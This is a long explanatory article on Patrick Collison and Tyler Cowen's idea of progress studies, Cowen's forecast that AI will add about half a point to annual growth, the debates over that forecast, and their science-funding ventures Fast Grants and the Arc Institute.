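# Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen on AI, progress and risk

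## Collison, Cowen and their shared idea of progress

Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, have worked together since the late 2010s on why some societies advance and others stall. In 2019 they proposed a field of research on this question, which they called progress studies. Both now often discuss artificial intelligence, but mostly separately. Collison does so in interviews and long posts on X, and Cowen on his blog and on podcasts. There are few records of them discussing AI with each other or signing a statement about it together, and the longest recorded conversation dates from January 2017.

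Collison has run Stripe since its founding in 2010. The company builds software that lets businesses accept and move money online, and its Stripe Atlas service helps people set up companies. Collison says Atlas accounted for around a quarter of new Delaware corporations as of mid-2026. He also co-founded the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. Stripe owns Stripe Press, which publishes books on economic and technological progress.

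Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason and, according to his author website, is chairman and general director of the university's Mercatus Center, a research institute. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since about 2003, hosts the podcast Conversations with Tyler and founded Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for social entrepreneurs. His books include *The Great Stagnation* (2011), *Average Is Over* (2013) and *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Athenaeum Review reports that his latest is a "generative book" on the rise and decline of marginalist economics and the AI revolution he expects next. He encourages readers to use an AI assistant alongside the book, or instead of reading it.

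### What they have said together

Cowen wanted Collison as a guest on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, and Collison agreed on condition that he ask the questions. They recorded *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler* (2017) at Stripe's San Francisco office on 25 January, and the episode came out on 12 April. AI comes up three times, although Cowen didn't include it in the list of topics in his blog announcement, *My Conversation with Patrick Collison*.

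Collison was the first to raise automation, asking about universal basic income and what to do "when the robots take all of our jobs". Cowen did not challenge the premise about robots. He had once supported a basic income but had changed his mind for political reasons. After the financial crisis, he said, people hated the idea of a neighbour getting mortgage relief that they did not get, and he expected similar resentment of a scheme in which those who work more pay for those who work less.

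Later Collison asked whether what Cowen calls the great stagnation was still going on. In his 2011 book, Cowen argued that growth in rich countries had slowed since about the 1970s because they had used up the easy gains: free land, a run of major inventions, and bright children who had not yet gone to school. Jon Baskin, who interviewed Cowen for The Point, quotes the book's term for the result, a "technological plateau". On stage in 2017, Cowen thought the plateau probably continued, but he gave a 30 per cent chance that the country was starting to climb out of it. He cited a year of strong wage growth, several years of better-controlled health costs, and information technology that had begun to change physical processes. Widespread use of driverless cars would convince him that the stagnation was over.

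Collison pressed him on why he had not been more hopeful two or three years earlier, when the companies doing such things already existed. Cowen answered that AI had since made him more hopeful. He had predicted in *Average Is Over* that it would develop faster than people thought, and it had then developed faster than he thought. To test whether the stagnation had ended, he proposed keeping a "molecules diary", a daily note of which molecules had affected your body. On this view, faster information is wonderful for academics and journalists, but plenty of people were about as happy with three television channels.

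The third mention came from an audience member, who asked whether culture might one day stem from AI. Cowen replied that much of the creativity in chess already did. Computer-made music and art had not yet impressed him, but he did not rule out that they might. AI did not come up as a danger. When Collison asked about extreme risks, Cowen named nuclear weapons as the most important issue in the world, a view he took from his doctoral adviser Thomas Schelling. Collison countered with cyber warfare and engineered pathogens.

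Their next joint work was the July 2019 Atlantic article that launched progress studies. Collison notes on his page of responses to the article that Mark Zuckerberg interviewed the two men together on the subject. In 2020 they ran Fast Grants, which quickly funded pandemic science. The venture capital firm a16z also published a piece they wrote with the biologist Patrick Hsu.

In December 2025, Collison and Cowen published *A Call for New Aesthetics*, which offered grants of $5,000 to $250,000 to artists, architects and designers who would try to define a look for the 21st century, as the Bauhaus had for the 20th. In it they took a minor joint position on AI. They wrote that AI presumably opened new opportunities, but that they had not seen much great work made with AI alone, so they were neutral on its use. They called it an open problem whether anyone could have prompted Suno, an AI music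 generator, into creating jazz if jazz did not exist. They also much preferred applicants to write their own applications.

By May 2026 they had chosen 28 grantees. In remarks that Cowen reposted in Marginal Revolution's *New Aesthetics awards* (2026), Collison wrote that AI seemed to be making people rethink things as fundamentally as industrialisation and photography had at the end of the 19th century. Cowen discussed the call in *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, on the software company Sana's podcast. He hoped that AI would bring enough wealth and intelligence for people to build public beauty again, but declined to predict that they would.

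### A science of progress

Many of the ideas in the 2019 article had already come up on stage in 2017, when Cowen told Collison that economists understood the causes of growth extremely poorly and that much of the explanation was cultural. He said anyone who wanted to know what makes Silicon Valley work should study Renaissance Florence, a city of perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 people.

Cowen and Collison's article *We Need a New Science of Progress* defines progress broadly, as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. In the passages that Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they claim that no broad intellectual movement exists to understand this advance or speed it up, and that the scholarship touching on it is "highly fragmented". Their main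 example, in the long extracts that New Savanna (2019) reproduced, is that the discoveries which raised everyone's living standards came from very small places. Today's equivalents, they say, include Silicon Valley for software and the Basel region for life sciences. They ask why Silicon Valley arose in California and not in Boston or Japan, and whether anyone could build such a place on purpose.

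Progress studies, as Collison and Cowen propose it, would examine successful people, organisations, institutions, policies and cultures, and then "attempt to concoct policies and prescriptions" for more progress, in words quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). Economic history, by contrast, can stop at explaining why the Industrial Revolution began where and when it did. They compare progress studies to medicine and the existing disciplines to biology, because a doctor has to treat the patient as well as understand the disease. The contrast works less well for innovation economics, whose practitioners have advised governments on patents and research subsidies for decades. Progress studies differs from that field mostly in scope. Collison and Cowen want to know why some laboratories train a string of Nobel laureates and others do not, which a study of tax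 credits would not examine.

### Why growth should matter so much

The article assumes that more progress would be good. Cowen made the moral argument for progress on his own, in *Stubborn Attachments*. Stripe Press, part of Collison's company, published the book, but that does not mean Collison shares its argument.

Cowen holds that a society should aim for the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain. His definition of growth covers GDP and goods that GDP misses, such as leisure and a decent environment. But he thinks a society may not violate basic human rights to grow faster, and it may not gamble with the survival of civilisation, since growth that ends in collapse is not sustained.

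The argument for economic growth depends mostly on compounding. An income that grows by 1 per cent a year will be about 2.7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 2 per cent will be about 7.2 times as large. The extra percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice in a given year, leaves people more than two and a half times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Few policies that merely redistribute a fixed income can match that over a century.

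The argument also assumes that those people count. Economists often discount future benefits. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit a century away shrinks by a factor of about 131, and the gap between 7.2 and 2.7 is worth roughly 3 per cent of one year's present income. Cowen had criticised discounting future well-being in a paper with the philosopher Derek Parfit in the early 1990s. Collison brought up the paper in the 2017 interview and asked whether anyone who cared that much about the distant future should worry more about the cultures that globalisation was using up. Cowen replied that unused cultures decay as well, and that concern for the future calls for both exploiting and preserving them.

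One weakness in the arithmetic is that it measures income, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. On the common assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the faster-growing society ends the century a bit under one and a half doublings ahead. That is still a large lead, but the lead in well-being grows linearly while the lead in income grows exponentially.

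### The case against progress studies

Academics first responded to the Atlantic article by saying that they already did what it proposed. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described "a flurry of righteous indignation" from scholars who pointed to the mass of existing work. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2019), in *Failure Studies*, treated the proposal as another of the new disciplines that established social scientists announce every so often. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* called it circular to argue that studying progress will bring more progress. Coyle was more sympathetic than her colleagues, because many crucial questions about how economies develop remain open and nobody has properly posed some of the others. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* offers what seems the best defence, that the openly normative aim is new even though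 the subject is not.

The label has caught on. Speaking without Collison in April 2025, in Niskanen Center's *Building a science of political progress* (2025), Cowen said that Britain and the Netherlands had or would soon have centres for something like progress studies, and that the movement had gone much better than he expected. He also counted as a success that America had "not regulated AI to death", though he added that this story was still in progress. None of this answers the charge that progress studies is redundant, since a field can flourish without finding anything that neighbouring fields had not already found.

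A harder objection is that institutions may not matter much. Dwarkesh Patel raised it with Collison around the start of 2024, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Patrick Collison*. Patel argued that ideas are getting harder to find and that progress depends on how many researchers a society can pay for. On this view, making the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, 10 per cent better would bring a one-off gain, after which growth would continue at its old rate. By the arithmetic above, an extra percentage point of annual growth would overtake that gain within ten years.

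Collison rejected the idea that money or headcount produces discoveries at a fixed rate. He estimated that the United States had about 1 per cent as many working scientists before the Second World War as after it, but said the first half of the twentieth century still produced "a lot of pretty good stuff". He also cited a survey of Fast Grants recipients in which 79 per cent said they would change their research programme a lot if they could spend their ordinary funding freely.

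Patel answered that the slowdown reaches well beyond the NIH, since computer chips have also needed exponentially more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. Collison's short answer on why so many sectors have slowed at once was "I don't know", but he offered a rival explanation. If a country keeps adding researchers in arrangements that make them unproductive, output per researcher falls just as it would if ideas were running out. Patel replied that the pre-war scientists may have been better, and that no reform can produce a hundred John von Neumanns. Collison pointed to Gerty and Carl Cori, whose laboratory in St Louis was good but not the most prestigious in the world. As he recalled, six of their students won Nobel prizes. He credited the laboratory's habits and organisation, which others could in principle copy, but he called how to copy them "the big open question". The survey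 does not settle the cause of the slowdown either, because scientists who would change direction might not discover more. Collison's evidence makes the institutional explanation plausible, but Patel's example of chips suggests it cannot be the whole explanation.

Others object that growth and the good are different things, and Cowen partly agrees. In 2017 he told Collison that Facebook had probably made people happier and more sociable, but that it had also weakened the culture in some ways, and that he disliked the trade-off. In 2025 he suggested as a starting hypothesis that rapid progress breaks a society's existing politics, so progress may be partly responsible for the present dysfunction. Collison's doubts are more recent. In an essay on Tocqueville, Collison (2026) wonders whether better outcomes from AI would also make people better.

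Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about human extinction, share with progress studies an interest in how technology can be steered, as Collier and Crawford note in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*. Under Cowen's survival condition, such risks matter too, and even a small one can offset much of the benefit of growth. If a society grows at 2 per cent a year but runs a 1 per cent annual risk of total collapse, its expected income is multiplied each year by 1.02 times 0.99, or 1.0098, which is slightly worse than growing at 1 per cent in safety.

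The argument then depends on whether faster technology adds such a risk, and on what avoiding it would require. Cowen said in 2017 that he took seriously Nassim Taleb's warning about a world too connected to contain a disaster, but that separating its parts enough to help would mean going back to the year 1500. When Patel raised biotechnology, Collison replied that malicious people could already do tremendous harm with known techniques, so a lack of new discoveries was not what held them back. He added that research on today's diseases was close to the best defence against engineered ones. He made an exception for technology that spreads existing knowledge, saying "Maybe, but maybe not" about whether the world would be fine if a language model could help anybody make and release smallpox.

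## How much AI will raise economic growth

Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth in the United States. He has repeated the forecast many times, always without Collison. He first gave a range of a quarter to half a point, in a Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). By the time Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference in 2024, he had settled on half a point. He kept that figure in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) but called it "very much a guess".

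Raising annual growth by half a point, from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent, would make an economy about 16 per cent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. In Cowen's 50-year example, an income of $80,000 per head grows to almost $215,000 at the lower rate and almost $275,000 at the higher one. He told Sana in 2026 that the extra growth would be enough to fix America's budget deficits.

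Cowen's forecast depends on institutions remaining slow to adopt AI. He said in the same interview that he would raise it immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI, but he thought this highly unlikely. He has not said when the extra growth should begin. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he gave 5 per cent as his upper bound.

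Cowen has barely changed his estimate since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a 2026 keynote in which he still had growth rising from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent. He sounded more confident in July 2026, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), when he told Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, that the information technology boom of 1995 to 1998 had raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point and that he would be "shocked" if AI did not do at least as much. Half a point now sounds more like his minimum than his best guess, although he gave no new estimate.

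### Why powerful AI might add so little

Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI experts about AI, and thinks most economists are "out to lunch" about its promise. But he also trusts the people who study how new technologies spread, and they never expect a rapid take-off. Electricity arguably took 40 years to spread through the economy. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than that, but still slowly.

His main reason is that much of the economy won't use AI well for a long time. In 2024 he added up government consumption, health care, education and the non-profit sector, and got roughly half of the American economy. Many of these organisations face little competition, so they won't quickly go out of business if they fail to use AI. He expects new organisations to take a generation to displace them.

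Even an organisation that wants to use AI will have bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up. Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI does 20 days of the work instantly. The process now takes 80 days, so the same people can produce 25 per cent more. A better AI can't raise output any further, because those 20 days are already gone. An AI that did the 20 days' work only ten times faster would still raise output by 22 per cent. Cowen's usual example is drug development, where ten times as many good ideas help little if regulators approve drugs at the old pace.

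The 25 per cent limit applies only if the process stays the same. Output would double if AI could take over half the days, and rise tenfold if it took over nine-tenths. Firms can also redesign a process to avoid its slow steps. So the argument depends on how many steps AI will eventually do, and how soon.

Cowen also draws on economists' O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole group. He compares it to basketball, where opponents can keep shooting over the weakest defender. Once AI does most of a job well, the weakest performer will be the human, and making the AI smarter will add little.

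These arguments explain why growth might fall short of Silicon Valley's predictions, but they don't obviously lead to half a percentage point. If half of the economy kept growing at 2 per cent and the other half grew at 10 per cent, total growth would start at 6 per cent. To keep the total at 2.5 per cent, the faster half could grow at only 3 per cent. Cowen's estimate therefore requires most of that half to be slow as well, and he thinks it will be. He told Sana that few sectors are free of bottlenecks. Software is the important exception. He expects AI to automate call centres much more fully within ten years, but they are a small part of most economies.

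Cowen also expects the slow sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. When a product becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on everything else. In a related effect that economists call cost disease, rising productivity in some industries raises wages even in industries that have not become more productive, such as hairdressing. Patel objected that cost disease happens because workers are scarce, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that the problem is more general, because if intelligence becomes abundant, production is limited by whatever else it needs. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he lists energy, data, regulation and "human stupidity" among these limits.

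Cowen also argues from history. American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent a year, and he admits that he cannot fully explain why. Electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise the rate. If AI is like them, it might only keep growth at 2 per cent.

The late 1990s are a better precedent for an increase in growth, but that increase was short. Acemoglu pointed out to Cowen that firms had been making the necessary investments for about 20 years before the boom, and that productivity growth over the whole period was not especially fast. He expects AI to bring one or two very good years in a decade. AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he was willing to raise his low estimate of their effect on productivity, but only a little.

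### Patel's case for faster growth

Patel argued for much faster growth using the work of Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who had spoken at the same conference the day before. Jones's *AI and Economic Growth* starts from the difference between ideas and objects. A million workers need a million computers, but one new idea can make any number of workers more productive. Ideas come from people, so the number of people looking for them matters a great deal.

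In a common version of the model, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to S^λ/A^β, where S is research effort and A is the level of productivity. λ is the return to adding researchers, which is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. For productivity to grow at a steady rate, S^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of productivity, so productivity must grow at λn/β.

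With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity grows by about 1.3 per cent a year if research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and by about 13 per cent if research effort grows by 40 per cent. AI might make the faster growth in research effort possible, since a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for.

Patel told Cowen that a tenfold increase in population would be enough for explosive growth in Jones's model, but that growth would be temporary. With the same values, a single tenfold jump in research effort would raise productivity growth from 1.3 to 13 per cent. But researchers would then use up the easier ideas more quickly. If research effort went back to growing at 4 per cent, productivity growth would fall to about 5 per cent after five years and 3.4 per cent after ten. Productivity growth would stay at 13 per cent only if research effort kept growing at 40 per cent.

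Cowen replied that Jones's model is "far too much a one-factor model". He argued that the world has gained a huge number of potential researchers as China, India and South Korea have developed, yet American growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently. He also returned to his example of Renaissance Florence, where so few people produced extraordinary art. He thinks the quality of the best people and institutions is what matters.

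Cowen's evidence from Asia is weaker than it looks. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing just to keep productivity growth steady. One would therefore expect the growth rate to stay flat even as the number of researchers rises. The evidence counts more against an older model by Paul Romer, in which having more researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Florence shows that a large population isn't necessary for great work, but ten cities like Florence would presumably have produced more of it.

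Cowen's stronger argument is that research needs more than researchers. If AI multiplies the number of scientists but not laboratories, energy or permission to run trials, total research effort will grow much more slowly than the number of AI scientists. The simple model also has productivity rising as soon as someone finds an idea, but in practice people take years to adopt it.

Jones (2026) now puts bottlenecks at the centre of his own account. *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He expects the tasks that AI can't do to delay its effects, perhaps for decades, but thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work at Anthropic, which approached him about a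 job after he had finished the article.

One of Jones's calculations is close to Cowen's forecast. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that in this calculation, which covers all cognitive labour, total GDP rises by 19 per cent over a few decades. Over 30 years, that would be about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Patel's best example was China, which grew at around 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen said that China had started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying existing technology, whereas America would have to invent new technology. But China also had committees, regulators and workers who had to learn new jobs, and these obstacles did not hold its growth to 2.5 per cent. So the example weakens Cowen's claim that people adopt things slowly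 more than his claim that new ideas are hard to turn into products.

Patel also thought that Cowen was contradicting himself. He asked why billions of extra brilliant minds would make so little difference if, as people in progress studies believe, reforming institutions such as the NIH could noticeably speed up growth. Cowen said that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that regulation and scarce energy would still limit growth. His position is consistent if institutions are the bottleneck, in which case better AI makes reform more valuable.

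### Does the forecast assume that AI will stall?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long response to the Patel interview, could make sense of Cowen's forecast only by assuming that AI stops improving much and nobody builds superintelligence. He granted that this might happen, but thought even Cowen's own expectations of AI implied more than half a percentage point of growth. If energy became the bottleneck, for example, the economy would already have grown a lot by then.

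Cowen rejects that assumption, and wrote in his February 2025 post that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do. Mowshowitz could still be right that the forecast depends on it, because a sufficiently capable AI might do the slow steps too. The O-ring argument works only while a human remains part of the process. When Sana's interviewer raised this, Cowen replied that some sectors would run on AI alone, but most of the economy would not for the next 20 or 30 years. He said people would still have to do physical work, persuade others, take legal responsibility and deal with politics.

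In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. They still call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, which would mean AI raises growth four to six times as much as Cowen expects. Bottlenecks may therefore prevent explosive growth but still allow growth well above 2.5 per cent.

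Anthropic's scenarios also cover a wide range, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year, according to Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Cowen's forecast is almost the same as the lowest scenario, which Anthropic calls "modest".

### Collison on productivity and new businesses

Collison has talked more about what AI has already done to the economy than about what it will do. In The a16z Show's *Patrick Collison on Stripe’s Early Choices, Smalltalk, and What Comes After Coding* (2026), Michael Truell, who runs the AI coding company Cursor, asked him whether AI was showing up in productivity figures. They recorded the episode in 2025 for Cursor's own podcast, and The a16z Show released it in February 2026. Collison is an investor in Cursor's parent company, according to the episode page.

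He saw no sign of an exponential take-off. He mentioned a new paper that had found no productivity gains from language models, though he had read only the abstract. American growth had been better than expected for two years, but he doubted that AI was the reason. If it were, growth should also have sped up in other countries, where people can use the same models, and mostly it had not. This comparison is reasonable but not decisive, since American firms may have adopted AI faster.

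Collison mistakenly attributed Cowen's forecast, that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He found it telling that an optimist would give such a low number. Clark had actually predicted that the American economy would be growing at 3 to 5 per cent in ten years, about 0.8 to 2.8 points above the 2.2 per cent that Cowen gave as the current average. Collison said that half a point would be a lot once it compounded, but he didn't adopt the figure as his own forecast.

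Collison and Cowen differ on whether growth statistics would fully capture AI's economic benefits. Collison told Truell that if AI massively improved the economy, GDP would show it. Cowen told Sana that workers already use AI to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and take the rest of the time as leisure, which GDP leaves out. He also thinks growth figures would understate the value of a cure for pancreatic cancer, because there is no earlier price to compare it with.

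By May 2026, Collison was much more upbeat. "The great stagnation seems to be over," he told Amjad Masad, head of the AI coding company Replit, in *The Best Time in History to Start a Company* (2026). He had just had lunch with the economist Nick Bloom, and they had discussed signs that productivity growth was picking up again. Collison's own evidence was about new businesses:

- Almost twice as many businesses started on Stripe in March 2026 as a year earlier. In April 2020, during the pandemic lockdowns, the increase had been about 50 per cent.
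- The average new business was earning slightly more than before, so the increase did not seem to come from trivial projects.
- About 20 per cent of start-ups charged their first customer within 30 days, up from 8 per cent in 2020.

Collison thought AI was probably the cause of the increase, but said "we don't definitively know". The increase had happened in almost every country, so it does better than GDP on the test he had described to Truell.

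These figures are good evidence that more people are starting online businesses and getting paid sooner. They are much weaker evidence about productivity, the output per hour of work across the whole economy. A new company may take its customers from an older one, and some founders may have left jobs where they produced just as much. Stripe's share of new businesses can also rise without any change in the total. Stripe handles so many Delaware incorporations that its sample is unusually large, but companies that incorporate there online are not typical of hospitals, schools or builders, the sectors Cowen expects to be slow.

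Stripe also has a commercial interest in the story, because it makes money when people start companies and take payments. Replit sells tools for building those companies.

Collison does not appear to have published a growth forecast. According to the summary published with the Masad interview, he said that the world economy could reach a quadrillion dollars, from about $120 trillion today. That would take about 72 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or 22 years at 10 per cent, so without a date the figure doesn't imply a particular growth rate. In Stripe's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison*, the hosts recalled opening their 2026 conference by declaring it day 119 of the "singularity", the point at which AI begins to drive its own improvement. They didn't say how this would affect growth.

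### What the data show so far

The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building data centres. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate its size. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the construction boom had made GDP only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.6 per cent higher including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

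Furman's 0.6 per cent does not confirm Cowen's half a point. It is the total effect since mid-2024, while Cowen means an extra half a point every year. The two figures also measure different things. Furman's measures spending, and a data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody later finds a good use for it. Cowen's forecast is about what people will produce with AI, which Furman left out. Furman believes AI has started to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

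Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, as Collison said, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains later.

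Cowen's forecast fits these findings, but so do forecasts of a much bigger increase that has not started yet. His forecast will also be hard to check. Furman estimates that an end to the data-centre and stock market booms would take about half a point off growth in the first year, enough to hide the half-point increase Cowen expects. Even without that, if productivity growth typically varies by about one point from year to year, it would take around 16 years of data to distinguish a half-point increase from chance with reasonable confidence. The increase of two or three points that Moll and Imas expect would be noticeable within a year or two of starting.

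## AI, science and scientific institutions

Cowen and Patel disagreed about how much new knowledge extra researchers would produce. Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen had tried to measure something similar in 2018, the year before Collison and Cowen proposed progress studies. They argued in The Atlantic that science was yielding less per dollar and per researcher than it used to.

### Is science getting less productive?

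Discoveries have no natural unit of measurement, so Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare them two at a time. In the sample question that Nanopolitan (2018) quotes, a physicist has to choose between the discovery of the neutron and that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. All the discoveries had won Nobel prizes, and Collison and Nielsen dated each by the year of the work, not the prize. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. The economist Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that a decade's score was the chance that scientists would choose a random discovery from that decade over a random one from another decade.

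Physicists gave the highest scores to the 1910s to the 1930s. UnHerd also mentions a good period in the 1960s, followed by an apparent decline. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, with no clear trend within it. Over the same decades, America trained many more scientists and spent much more public money on research.

Even a flat score is disappointing, because a larger pool of research should produce better winners. If the importance of results follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Clancy therefore thinks that flat scores in chemistry and medicine also fit the idea that science is getting harder. But the scores only rank discoveries and don't measure how much more important one is than another, so we can't use them to calculate how far the return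 on a dollar has fallen.

The main objection is that recent work has had less time to prove itself. Physicists have had a century to see what followed from quantum mechanics. According to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen stopped their comparison at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committee had honoured only three physics discoveries made since 1990. They took this shortage as a bad sign, but it could also mean that the committee has a backlog and wants to reward older scientists before they die.

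Clancy doubts this, because the committee still honours recent work if it is important enough. In 2020 it awarded a prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, less than ten years after the main discoveries. But a committee with a backlog could still make exceptions, so this is weak evidence. His evidence from patents is better, since inventors have little reason to flatter senior scientists. Among American patents that cite academic papers, the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015.

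The sample was also small. The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*, a hostile blog post, says 93 of about 1,000 physicists responded. Later work using other measures is also disputed. Russell Funk and his co-workers found that "disruptive" discoveries became rarer between the mid-1940s and 2010, but The New World reports that critics question whether anyone can measure disruption reliably.

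Collison and Nielsen suggested that science had stayed too long in established fields, and hoped that new fields would speed it up again. They did not conclude that it was running out of discoveries. Cowen's paper *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* cites their article.

### Fast Grants

Collison and Cowen soon had a chance to try funding science differently. In March 2020, during a five-minute phone call, they decided that the NIH was responding too slowly to the pandemic (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*). Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on COVID-19. "It was a bit like put up or shut up," Cowen recalled. With the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, they set up Fast Grants in about ten days.

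Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and promised first-round applicants a decision within 48 hours. The organisers extended this to 14 days for the second round, in July 2020. Applicants had to run an academic laboratory and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. The form took less than half an hour to complete. Winners could spend the money on any COVID-19 research if they sent a short monthly update and posted their papers publicly. Universities could take no more than 10 per cent for overheads.

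The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most but got 4,000 in the first week (RealKM, *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models*, 2021). The total eventually passed 6,000 (Nature news, *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science*, 2021). Twenty early-career scientists reviewed the applications. At least three read each proposal, and it could win even if only one or two were very enthusiastic. This rule gave unusual ideas a better chance, because a committee that averages its scores would probably reject a proposal that one reader loves and two dislike.

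Fast Grants had made more than 100 grants worth over $18 million just over two weeks after its organisers had the idea, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020). It eventually raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 each. Only about 4 per cent of the 6,000 applications succeeded, but at half an hour each, writing all of them would have taken scientists about 3,000 hours, less than two years of one person's working time.

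One grant went to the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test that uses saliva. The team could not get money in time from its own school of public health, although Yale had an endowment of over $30 billion.

The founders later surveyed the recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) gives the main results:

- 64 per cent said that the work would not have happened without the grant (Nature's article has 67 per cent).
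- 32 per cent said that it had sped up their work by a few months.
- 57 per cent spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.
- 78 per cent would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. This is the result that Collison later quoted to Patel as 79 per cent.

Only about 80 people answered, and all of them had won a grant. Winners have reason to think well of the programme, and those who felt most frustrated with ordinary funding may have been the most likely to apply and to reply. If none of the recipients who didn't answer would have changed course, the 78 per cent would fall to about 24 per cent. Even then, many scientists would be working on something other than what they think best. The first figure is less reliable, because a winner can't know whether another funder would have paid a month later.

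The survey also can't show whether the grants produced better science. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, told Nature that an important question was whether the results matched those of traditional funding in quality and impact. The founders had thousands of rejected applicants, so they could in principle have compared projects that barely got a grant with those that just missed one.

In their joint article, Collison, Cowen and Hsu praised America's commitment to funding science but criticised its reliance on one cautious funding model. They did not propose abolishing the NIH, but asked why its method should be so dominant, even if it is best for most research. Cowen acknowledged to Nature that NIH grants had paid for much of the work behind mRNA vaccines. The economist Donna Ginther defended some of the caution because public agencies spend taxpayers' money and have less tolerance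 for failure.

Government agencies can also move quickly when the law allows it. The think tank IFP found that the National Science Foundation's two rapid programmes usually provided money in less than a month, while a typical federal science grant takes 9 to 12 months to review. The programmes were fast because Congress had allowed the agency to skip peer review. This finding supports the founders' argument for having several kinds of funding.

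Collison discussed Fast Grants with Patel at the start of 2024 in *Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*. He didn't know whether the NIH or other agencies had reviewed their own performance. Patel suggested that an AI crisis might need something similar to Fast Grants, with Collison in charge. Collison declined, saying that Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, had succeeded under an expert, Moncef Slaoui, and that people should find someone like him for whatever problem they faced.

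He was cautious about AI itself, saying that forecasters had done badly for years and that much depended on whether scaling laws would hold. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. He did expect the "adaptability premium" to rise a great deal over the next decade, which is also the best argument for having something like Fast Grants ready before a crisis.

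### The Arc Institute and AI in biology

Collison founded the Arc Institute in 2021 with Hsu and the scientist Silvana Konermann. When he announced it, he wrote that Fast Grants had made him more confident that there were good ways of organising science that few people had tried. Donors pledged $650 million. Arc funds its scientists for eight years and lets them change direction whenever they like. Fast Grants was meant to produce results within six months, but both programmes are based on the idea that a good scientist is the best judge of how to spend the money.

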